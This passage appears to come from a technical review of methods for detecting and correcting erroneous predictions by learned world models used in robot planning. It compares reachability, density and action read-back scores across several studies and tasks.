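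The same gradient $s(\hat z)$ can be used to correct a prediction by taking the usual denoising step from $\hat z$ to $\hat z + \sigma^2 s(\hat z)$. This improved nearly every prediction, but only slightly, by an average of 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% in the maze. A single correction at the start of a rollout soon lost its effect. Correcting every step on Wall reduced the error after nine steps from 2.83 to 2.73.

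Alrasheed and colleagues explain the small gains by splitting the error into two parts. One part moves the prediction off the set of reachable states, and the gradient can undo it. The other part moves the prediction along that set to a valid state other than the one that occurs, and no score on states can detect or correct it.

The MEND experiments used recorded actions, not actions chosen by a planner, and did not use MEND in a planner. A planner's search would favour the errors that MEND misses, so MEND's AUROC on planned transitions may be lower.

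### Which errors each score can catch

The studies disagree most sharply on Wall, where two of them used DINO-WM. Alrasheed and colleagues found that the mismatch between the given action and the one read back detected wrong predictions no better than chance, but Tian and colleagues nearly doubled success by penalizing a similar mismatch.

The choice of actions probably explains this. With recorded actions, the model's predictions usually match the action even when they are wrong in other ways. CEM searches for unusual actions that the predictions don't match, so an error that is rare in recordings can be common among a planner's final plans.

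The next table shows which wrong predictions an ideal version of each score would flag for the delivery robot.

| Wrong prediction | Density of predicted state | Reachability | Action read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counter vanishes as the robot drives past | yes | yes | no |
| One slow step takes the robot across the kitchen | no | yes | yes |
| A forward step passes through the counter | no | yes | no |
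| A left turn moves the robot to the right | no | no | yes |
| A forward step works where the wheels would slip | no | no | no |

Jing and Boularias, whose VAE penalty improved planning, deliberately trained their world model on little data. A poorly trained model is more likely to predict scenes that match no recording, as in the first row. Judging by eye, they also found that predictions were closer to the real outcomes with the penalty. The released models that Tian and colleagues tested make realistic predictions, so these models' errors belong in the lower rows, where a density over predicted states cannot help.

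On Wall, CEM's plans improved for 11 rounds of search before they got worse, so a score that looks adequate after 10 rounds may fail after 30. Tests of a score should therefore run for as many rounds as the planner will, with the score included in the objective.

Scoring actions together with states should help catch some of the errors that state scores miss. In the UNISafe car task, a density over the latent state and action missed far fewer unsafe states than a density over the latent state alone. But on Cube each action is normal by itself, so the score would have to cover the whole block of actions together with the state.

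A planner could penalise both low reachability and a mismatch in the actions, which would cover the first four rows of the table. Neither Alrasheed and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues tested that combination in a planner. It would still not detect the slipping wheels, because both the action and its predicted result are ordinary. Only new recordings from the slippery floor would reveal the error.
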